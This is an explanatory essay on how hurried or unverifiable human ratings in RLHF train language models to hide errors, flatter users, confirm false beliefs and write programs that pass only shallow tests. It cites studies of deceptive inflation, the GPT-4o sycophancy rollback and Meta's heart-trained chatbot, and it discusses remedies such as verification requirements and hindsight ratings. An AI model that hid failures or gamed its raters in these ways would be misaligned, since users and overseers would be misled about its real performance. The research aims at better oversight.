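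A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points to the user. A log that mentions only the drivers looks as if it is worth 1 − p × (5 + r). Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 5, the assistant benefits from hiding errors as long as the user's suspicion is below 50%. The table shows average results when suspicion is 20% and the CUDA installation works half the time.

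| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −1 |
| Tries CUDA and leaves errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 1 | 5 |

Training on this user's choices favors an assistant that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant looks better than the best assistant would because the user overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive.

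A very suspicious user causes a different problem. Suppose the user's suspicion is 80% and the CUDA installation works only one time in five. The best choice is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1 point, but the short log makes it look like −7 to the user. Training instead favors trying CUDA with errors visible, which is worth −1 on average and looks that way to the user. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for cases like this, where the assistant gives up real value so that the user won't underestimate it. In another of their examples, an assistant prints a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that it installed a package.

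Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same log and the developer has unlimited comparisons. In these cases, if training settles on behavior that looks best but isn't, and the truly best behavior doesn't look best, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates part of the theory as an inequality. A worse assistant can look best only if the user's errors favor it by at least as much as the real value it loses. In the table, hiding errors loses 2.5 points of real value and gains 4 from the user's mistake.

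The theory also assumes a single rater who works out how likely each hidden course of events is and then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Real people don't reason this way. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The rater in the theory also doesn't know how the assistant usually behaves. A rater who knew this exactly, and reasoned perfectly, would value the assistant correctly on average even without seeing a log. Real users may come closer to being such a rater as they learn from experience that an assistant hides errors.

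A developer who knows what the rater believes can correct for it, at least partly. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of their examples. Standard training never found the best behavior. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three versions, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Sometimes the rater's choices don't contain enough information to make the correction. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had chosen to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user values each case separately.

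Nobody can list a person's beliefs about every possible course of events in a real task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment the paper cites, raters watching a video sometimes praised a hand that was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that the raters believed the hand had grasped it, training can attribute the praise to grasping.

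The extension also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof too hard for them. Lang and Forré show that the developer needs only a model flexible enough to represent the rater's beliefs, not an exact model of them, and they suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the practical test to later work.

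Li and colleagues object that methods based on beliefs still need someone to specify those beliefs in advance, which is hard in open-ended tasks. Instead, they train a second AI model to look for deception in the full record of what the assistant did, and the assistant loses reward when a separate verifier confirms a finding. A program with access to the hidden error therefore does the checking, but the verifier can also make mistakes.

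A full record of the interaction doesn't show consequences that come later. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues' theory counts only what happens during the interaction, but a user may also mispredict what will happen after acting on an answer. The shop owner could read every line of the plain script's log and still not foresee the trouble with refunds a month later.

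## What models learned from hurried or unchecked feedback

OpenAI and Meta have described what happened after they trained models on users' clicks, and researchers at Anthropic have compared clicks with what users said about acting on the advice. None of them reported how closely the raters had read the answers, so these cases give only indirect evidence about engagement. The results could also be explained by people reading an answer closely, checking it and still preferring to be flattered.

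Raters may reward flattery because they didn't check the answers or because they like it even after checking, and the two explanations call for different remedies. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 1 higher for quality than a flattering, wrong one, measured in log-odds of being chosen. If flattery adds 0.5 to the wrong answer's score among people who have checked both, 62% of them still choose the correct one, so getting more people to check would help. If it adds 1.5, only 38% do, and a developer who persuaded every rater to check would still train the model to flatter.

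### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI began rolling out on April 24, 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

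OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.1 higher. These weights are invented because the company's account doesn't give the real ones.

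The update also changed the model's memory of earlier chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery. We therefore can't tell from this incident how much of the flattery came from thumbs data.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users. The few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test shared a weakness with the training. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that learned to flatter will do well in both.

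Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each model before launch, said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured flattery. The company released the model because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The experts had probably spent much longer with the model than most people spend on a rating, which fits the idea that shallow feedback caused the problem. But they also knew the company's written principles for how its models should behave, so they may have applied a different standard. Some experts worried more about tone and style than about flattery. The test users may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it.

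User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognized the problem after the release. This counts slightly against the idea that people simply like flattery, though the users who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up.

The company promised to test for flattery before each launch and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when the A/B test looked good. It planned to let volunteers try a model early in some cases, though their feedback would have its own selection bias. None of the promised changes requires ordinary users to check an answer before they rate it.

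### Hearts and goodbyes

A Meta experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it varied the weight on users' heart reactions while keeping the other weights fixed. Users of the Meta AI chatbot add a heart by pressing and holding an answer, and only about 0.1% of answers get one.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example. A user who copied a correct answer and never returned to the chat therefore had the same effect on the reward model as a user who hated the answer.

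They then tuned three versions of Llama, Meta's own language model, with different weights on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.53 |
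| 0.1 | About 1,097 | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The gains in hearts are 9.7% and 28%. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

Both versions trained for hearts ended their answers with about half as many questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, but their answers stayed about the same length. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish.

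People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight used the word in about 21,000 more answers per million than the baseline did. If those answers got hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to notice than a repeated word. Among common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

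Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are easy to misread because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 16% drop, from 1.53 to 1.28, corresponds to a prediction that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56% of the time. Most users would need to see many answers to notice this loss.

The reward model was very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style. One possible reason is that people rarely check facts before adding a heart. Another is that they mostly give hearts for comfort and company, where there is little to check.

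A heart on a goodbye may well come from someone who read every answer and found the conversation useful. That person is judging the whole conversation, but the training credits the heart to the last answer. There is some evidence that hearts reflect real satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. That relationship was measured before Meta trained a chatbot to collect hearts, and it may be weaker for hearts that a chatbot has learned to attract.

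### Which answer gets the credit

Another group at Meta studied several kinds of clicks while building chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and decided against using them as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes four biases the group found.

| What users did | What a reward model learned |
|---|---|
| Ignored an early clarifying question and clicked thumbs-up on the final answer | To prefer a wordy answer to a question |
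| Clicked thumbs-up at the end of a chat, among thanks and good wishes | To prefer flattery |
| Clicked thumbs-up at different rates for different tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images | To recognize the task instead of judging the answer |
| Were already pleased or annoyed by earlier answers | To score the earlier conversation instead of the latest answer |

More careful raters wouldn't necessarily remove these biases. Suppose the shop owner asks for a script, and the model first asks which column holds the order numbers. The owner answers without rating the question, then runs the finished script on real orders and clicks thumbs-up when it works. The owner has engaged with the output far more deeply than most raters, yet a reward model trained on the clicks learns to score scripts above questions.

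Nie and colleagues based their main reward on trained annotators' choices and used clicks only to help rank candidate answers. For each prompt, a model generates several answers, and the best-scoring one can become a training example. Ranking cancels out any bias that raises every candidate's score equally, such as bias from the type of task or the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Ranking doesn't remove a preference for wordiness or flattery, because some candidates are wordier or more flattering than others. It does limit the damage, because the training examples can only be answers that one of the existing models has already written. This also makes it harder to learn anything new from the clicks.

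On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12 of Meta's chatbot higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12 to a random group of users, engagement among those who chatted with it at all was 2.9% lower than in the comparison group. The researchers now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Since the main reward came from trained annotators, this failure suggests that developers can over-optimize even for carefully collected ratings.

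Some bad habits may not come from ratings. In one test, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number in the chatbot's answers still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier answers in the same conversation.

Nie and colleagues also measured the effect of disagreement between annotators. Three annotators judged each pair of answers by how engaging they were. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs with a unanimous verdict and another on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On unanimous pairs, both models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a model without this training. On single verdicts, the model trained on unanimous pairs scored 59%, the same as the model without this training.

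Scattered disagreement did little harm in training, but in testing it hid a real improvement. A company with a limited budget for careful ratings might do better to spend it on the test set. The researchers warn that this may not hold for factual accuracy.

### Liking the advice, then acting on it

Most companies want their chatbots to be useful as well as engaging, so it matters whether people like answers that later harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for three risks to users' judgment. Claude might confirm a false belief, make moral judgments for the user, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing messages to the user's partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million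 conversations from December 2025.

The researchers studied 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. For each of the three risks, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe signs of it.

Part of the difference could come from timing. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025, and risky conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. Suppose risky conversations make up 2% of ratings in a period when 75% of all ratings are positive, and 6% in an equally large period when 83% are. Even if users rate them like other conversations from the same period, 81% of their ratings will be positive, compared with 79% overall. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area but reported only results pooled over the whole period.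 A month-by-month comparison would be more convincing.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who regretted an action gave far fewer. Some of those with regrets had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, and later felt it didn't sound like them.

The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the user regretted it and blamed Claude's influence. This excludes people who acted on the advice and were pleased with the result, so the low ratings largely result from the definition. They are weak evidence that people rate advice more accurately once they have acted on it.

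The users with false beliefs are more informative because some of them had also acted on them. In one group of about 50 cases, users ended relationships, canceled subscriptions or sent angry messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Some lost money or became isolated, but most still believed the theories. Many would probably have clicked thumbs-up again if asked for a new rating at that point.

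Each thumbs-up in this study applied to a whole conversation, and users chose whether to rate. Nobody asked them to compare the conversation with a more cautious alternative. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they would have missed a user who regretted the advice a week later and never told Claude. They expected people who noticed and disliked these risks to give lower ratings, but they also suggest that many people may sincerely want to hand over decisions.

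A reward model doesn't have to copy this preference. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to take over, kept the 360 most likely to do so, and sampled 32 answers to each. As the reward model was given more of these answers to choose from, the share of risky choices barely rose or fell.

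It was also hard to tell which answers in the test were worse. In one conversation, a tired user with a work deadline hadn't eaten and asked the chatbot to decide what to do next. The reward model gave 0.838 to an answer that told the user to stop and eat, and −0.139 to one that suggested the same thing but left the decision to the user. The AI model that graded the answers rated the first one as risky, but a careful reader could reasonably prefer its plain instruction. The researchers acknowledge that their grader was inconsistent, so the real effect may be smaller than they measured.

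A company might hope to avoid these difficulties by rewarding a slower signal than clicks, such as whether people come back. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues tested this idea with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They simulated 1,500 conversations and, at each turn, chose the answer most likely to prompt a particular user behavior.

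Researchers who chose answers only to make simulated users agree with the chatbot got 95% of the increase in predicted return visits that they got from a mix of 26 behaviors. An easy way to win agreement is to tell people what they already believe. Choosing answers for social approval also led the simulated users to write shorter messages, which the researchers interpret as opening up less. Rewarding longer messages was no better, because it brought out more distress and brooding.

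These results suggest that flattery can keep people coming back as well as get a quick click, which supports the rival explanation. The evidence is limited because the users were simulated. In earlier comparisons where the simulation and a live experiment both found a clear change in return visits, their results agreed on its direction 86% of the time.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

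*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which one small language model was tuned to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the tuning, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes and could run each program on tests they wrote themselves. Flattery is a poor explanation for the results, because the judges had no opinions at stake and earned more money for being right.

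| Task | What the tuning rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts of people with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted votes of Arena visitors | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers that people approved was 24.1 percentage points higher after tuning in the first reading experiment and 18.3 points higher in the programming one. The tuned models were hardly more accurate than before, so someone who relied on these judges would have overestimated how much the models had improved.

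The judges made an effort. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the tuning, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to rely heavily on the argument that came with each answer. After tuning, these arguments were less often self-contradictory, and the readers found the invented or selectively quoted evidence in them more persuasive.

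The programming experiment is the better evidence about shallow checking because Wen and colleagues built a shallow check into the training. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests available for a typical problem. This reward correlated more strongly with the human judges' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

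The tuned model became good at passing simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly organized. The tuned model's wrong programs were generally more tangled, so judges found them harder to understand and relied more on their own tests.

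The reading experiments are weaker evidence that hurried ratings caused the problem. The people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet approved mistakes increased about as much as they did with votes from Arena. Only the people who judged the finished models had a time limit, and they might have caught more mistakes with an hour. The models were also small even for 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

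Wen and colleagues then repeated the tuning but rewarded correct answers, using the answer key for the reading questions and the full set of tests for the programs. This time accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. On the reading task, the arguments were often so unconvincing that judges said they were unsure.

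## Requiring raters to show that they checked or used the output

Wen and colleagues could reward correct answers because they had an answer key. Most outputs don't have one, but a developer can still set a verification requirement, a rule that a rating counts only if the rater supplies evidence of having checked the output. Kittur, Chi and Suh tried an early version in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (2008). They paid workers 5 cents per article to rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles, then compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

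In the first round, raters also had to write what would improve the article. Nearly half the comments were useless. Some raters wrote "None" or pasted the same sentence under every article. In the second round, raters first had to count the article's references, images and sections and give four to six keywords that summarized it.

| | Comment required | Counts and keywords required |
|---|---|---|
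| Ratings | 210 | 277 |
| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Median time per rating (minutes) | 1:30 | 4:06 |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The researchers wanted faking a believable answer to take as much work as giving an honest one. Raters have to look at the article to find keywords, and they can also tell from the questions that somebody may check their answers.

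Kittur and colleagues didn't assign people to the two rounds at random, and the rounds drew different raters. Eight people produced 73% of the suspect ratings in the first round, and perhaps few people like them turned up for the second. Their absence couldn't explain the whole improvement, though, because among everyone else in the first round, at least 27% of ratings were suspect for their speed or an empty comment, compared with at most 9% of all ratings in the second. The figures for invalid comments also exaggerate the change somewhat, because the researchers rejected "well written" as a comment in the first round, although an honest reader with no complaints might write that.

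The rise in correlation is much less certain. With only 14 articles, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.81, and for the second from 0.20 to 0.88. The second round also had about 20 ratings per article instead of 15, which makes the averages steadier.

Counting references takes time and draws raters' attention to something administrators also look at. Kittur and colleagues think this is partly why the ratings agreed better. But a rater can count 40 references without opening one, so the extra minutes spent on the article don't show that anyone checked its facts.

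### What a developer can ask for

One current method is to have raters mark the passages they like and dislike. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had four annotators do this for pairs of long answers to difficult questions. The annotators ticked boxes to explain each mark, then chose the better answer. A pair took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for a plain choice, so collecting this evidence took only 9% longer. The annotators probably spent most of their time reading and comparing the two long answers, which a plain choice also requires. With short replies, marking would probably increase the total time by a much larger percentage.

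A mark in the last paragraph is decent evidence that the rater got that far, but it's hard to tell whether the mark is sensible. When all four annotators judged the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which answer was better and hardly at all on the exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so annotators who marked different passages may still have held the same opinion. For the same reason, a developer can't find careless raters by looking for unusual marks.

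The marks were useful for training. The researchers had a small language model rewrite each passage that an annotator disliked, then trained the model to prefer the new version. In comparisons judged by people, it scored 169 Elo points higher than a model trained on plain choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from just over half to about 80%. The gain came from the rewrites, so it doesn't show that marking passages made anyone choose more carefully.

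Raters can also explain what is wrong with an answer. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that write messages for a user and may reveal private details. They recruited 599 people to compare pairs of messages, say whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, and explain their answers. After trial runs, the researchers added a minimum length for explanations and a warning for answers that contradicted each other. An AI model then scored how specific each explanation was. The researchers reviewed the work of raters with many poor explanations and deleted everything by those they judged careless.

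These annotators also had help with checking. After submitting a judgment, they saw an AI-written list of the information in each message and could change their minds. The list didn't mark which information was private or relevant. Showing it only after the first judgment was a sensible precaution, because AI-written arguments strongly swayed raters in Palta's experiment.

### Planted questions and bonuses

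A developer can test raters' attention without asking for explanations by including pairs of answers where the correct choice is known and paying a bonus for choosing correctly. In their work on inattentive annotators, Liu and colleagues gave 90 people nine pairs each and asked which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the nine pairs determined a bonus worth half the base pay. Those two pairs looked like the others for 45 people, and for the other 45 they included an instruction to pick a particular answer to get the bonus.

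| Type of planted question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if both right | Accuracy, if at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like any other pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an open instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, but an 11-point gap is less than one answer per person over seven pairs. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

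If each question has two possible answers, asking only two lets too many careless raters through, since someone who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. That person would almost never get ten right. But if the developer requires a perfect score on ten questions, about 40% of raters who answer each one correctly 95% of the time will fail too.

The answer key may also be wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used AI models to find doubtful labels in four existing datasets about whether one text supports another, and had two experts settle the disputes. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the sampled labels were wrong. If 6% of a developer's planted answers are wrong, a rater who makes no mistakes has only a 54% chance of a perfect score on ten planted questions.

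A bonus also encourages people to do just enough to earn it. As a company plants more questions, someone well above the pass mark becomes almost certain to pass, and can take less care until they are only slightly above it. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, a company that wants a fixed level of care therefore has to adjust the pass mark whenever it adds questions.

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares such a bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under both schemes, the company loses something because it can't observe effort directly. With n checked labels per rater, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under rising pay. Going from 10 to 100 checked labels would cut it to about a fifth with the bonus and to a tenth with rising pay. These rates leave out the starting size of each loss, so they don't show which scheme is cheaper for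 a small job.

The company could have an expert inspect ordinary labels instead of planting questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* examines four datasets, and in three of them even an ideal inspector would need roughly 100 to 500 labels from each annotator, because many pairs are so close that careful people disagree about them. A company that could afford this might as well pay the experts to do the rating.

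### Giving raters the means to check

Many raters can't check an answer using only what is on their screen, however much a developer pays them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. The researchers started with an existing reward model, added labels made in one of three ways, and measured the new model's average score on standard tests.

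| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The notes, plus search engines and other tools, with rules for using them | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same people labeled a different set of pairs each time. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may only reflect differences between the sets. The 3.2-point gain is too large to explain that way. It is better evidence than a longer reading time, because the researchers measured the reward model itself.

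Some of the gain may have come from AI, since annotators could also consult advanced AI models, though they were not allowed to leave the whole decision to one. In a related test, filtering the data with AI models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, which suggests that the people contributed a good deal. The researchers acknowledge that using fixed guidelines for consistency leaves less room for minority tastes.

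### Evidence that someone used the answer

A rater can read and search thoroughly and still miss problems that appear only in use. In the earlier example of the shop owner's two scripts, only running the plain script on the shop's real orders revealed that it dropped every order without a postcode. Proof of use is therefore the strongest evidence a rater can offer. For a script, that proof could be the merged file, the error message or a log from the company's own software. Requiring it is much stricter than a shop's verified-purchase rule.

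People given two answers rarely use both. If the answers are scripts, a user will run one and throw the other away, so a report that script A crashed doesn't show how script B would have done. To compare the scripts fairly, a company could give similar users one or the other at random and ask all of them what happened.

Using an output doesn't always expose its mistakes. In Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, most people who had acted on conspiracy theories still believed them afterwards. It therefore helps to ask users about something they can observe, such as whether the totals in the merged sheet matched the bank statement, as well as whether they are still satisfied.

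### Rating with hindsight

Hindsight feedback consists of ratings that people give after seeing the real or simulated consequences of relying on an answer. Waiting for real consequences can take months, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm so that a company can collect their ratings. *RLHS* describes a method that shows raters simulated consequences instead.

The method addresses a foresight problem. Someone who rates shopping advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. A chatbot can get a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the customer more hopeful, so training rewards both.

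With hindsight simulation, the customer reads the advice and decides what to buy. A separate AI model then simulates the outcome, and the customer gives a rating only after seeing it. The model can simulate the outcome without reading the conversation, so a false claim about a television can't improve how the simulated television turns out.

The mathematical argument concerns how far ahead the rater can see. Suppose the value of each later step lies within a range of width R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Everything that happens after step N can then change the difference between two outcomes by at most

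γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, this is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10 and less than 0.05 when N is 50. So a rater who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula and sees enough of the consequences will choose almost as if they had seen all of them. This guarantee is for consequences that really happen, so it doesn't cover a simulation that gets them wrong.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated shop. Each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about it because only the chatbot could see the product details. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. AI models played the customers and gave the ratings.

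| What the chatbot learned from | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, with a large model simulating outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, with the chatbot's own small model simulating them | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did. Training on immediate ratings also did harm outside shopping, lowering another model's accuracy from 57% to 50% on questions that test whether a model can recognize made-up answers. After hindsight training, that model's accuracy was 58%.

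The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two finished chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so a company that relied on immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the better one. This is strong evidence for the foresight problem, at least when users can't check a claim for themselves.

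The study is weaker evidence that hindsight would work as well elsewhere. The researchers assigned each participant a requirement and showed them replies that the chatbots had generated in advance. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, which is nearly what the true-value score measures, but they never used the product. In a harder case, such as advice about changing jobs, it might be unclear which consequences to show.

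### When the simulated consequences are wrong

In the shop, the small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one, but customers still ended up better off. According to the paper, this is because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes through what it tells the customer.

The chatbot can still benefit from the simulator's errors through what it recommends. Suppose the simulator overrates one brand of laptop. Customers who buy that brand will appear to do well, so training will teach the chatbot to recommend it, even though the chatbot never says anything false. Or suppose the simulator assumes that every order has a postcode. The shop owner's plain script will then look faultless, and raters will approve more scripts like it, perhaps more confidently than before because they believe they have seen the script in use.

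More simulated ratings would only repeat these mistakes. To find them, a developer would have to follow up with a random sample of real users and compare their outcomes with the simulator's predictions. *RLHS* also acknowledges that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

### Rewarding what is easy to judge

Requiring raters to show that they checked an answer can push them toward the parts that are easiest to document. Raters can confirm that a link works in a minute, but they need much longer to decide whether the linked article supports the claim. If a developer accepts either check as proof, answers with many working links will tend to be rated higher.

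Something similar happened in the privacy experiment. Annotators could usually judge a leak from the message in front of them. They would have needed the emails and calendars the assistant had read to notice that a message left out something important, but the researchers showed them only the two messages. They therefore relied mainly on details that one message contained and the other lacked. They marked only about one message in six as incomplete, so the researchers left those labels out when training a reward model.

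They then trained small assistants with either this reward model or an AI judge that could read all the annotations for each task, including the explanations. The table gives the results for an assistant based on Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Leaked something | Left something out | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Reward model trained on preferences and leak labels | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
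| AI judge with all the annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |

The assistant leaked less with the reward model, partly because it told people less. The AI judge did better on every measure, which suggests that detailed evidence is worth keeping even after the rater has chosen. But the written explanations may not explain all of the improvement, because the judge also had the labels for missing information and notes on the same task it was scoring.

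### Reasons that come after the choice

A rater's written reason may not be what led to their choice. Someone who has already picked the shop owner's tidy script can easily find a fault in the other one, such as a lack of comments. That criticism is true and specific, so it would probably pass an audit like the one by Tamber and colleagues, even though the rater ran neither script.

It may help to ask raters for this evidence before they give their judgment. Kittur's raters had to count and summarize before they gave a score, and CH-Wang's annotators marked both answers before they chose. Tamber's annotators stated and explained their preference in the same step. None of these studies compared different orders. Asking first can't fully solve the problem, because raters often decide partway through an answer, as de Langis and colleagues found when they tracked how raters read.

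Evidence is more convincing when it could have contradicted the rater's choice. If a rater comparing two scripts must run both on the same sample file and submit the outputs, those outputs will show if one crashed, whichever one the rater chose. A developer can also ask raters for the worst fault in the answer they preferred, which is harder to make up after reading only the first few lines.

### When an AI supplies the evidence

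When Kittur and colleagues ran their experiment, writing a fake summary took a person about as much effort as writing a real one. Now a language model can write a fake summary in seconds. In 2024, Nahum and colleagues described crowd workers as increasingly reliant on AI. The later report that some of OpenAI's own trainers had cheated with AI suggests that closer supervision doesn't prevent this.

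Planted questions offer little protection against raters who paste everything into a chatbot, because such raters would probably still pass and collect the bonus. A language model can easily follow an instruction to select Response 1. The disguised questions are harder for a person to spot, but Liu and colleagues chose them from the pairs on which a reward model was most confident, so this method selects questions that an AI can answer. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded human choice more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs where it was most confident.

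Raters can also use a chatbot to fool an AI model that audits their explanations, because chatbots are good at writing specific, fluent reasons. Minimum times and lengths catch only raters who don't bother to wait or to ask the chatbot for another sentence.

It would be better to plant pairs that AI models tend to get wrong and careful people get right. These pairs get harder to find as models improve, and someone has to check the answers by hand. A log from the company's own tools is harder to forge than a written paragraph, but an AI agent can also open the links and run the code.

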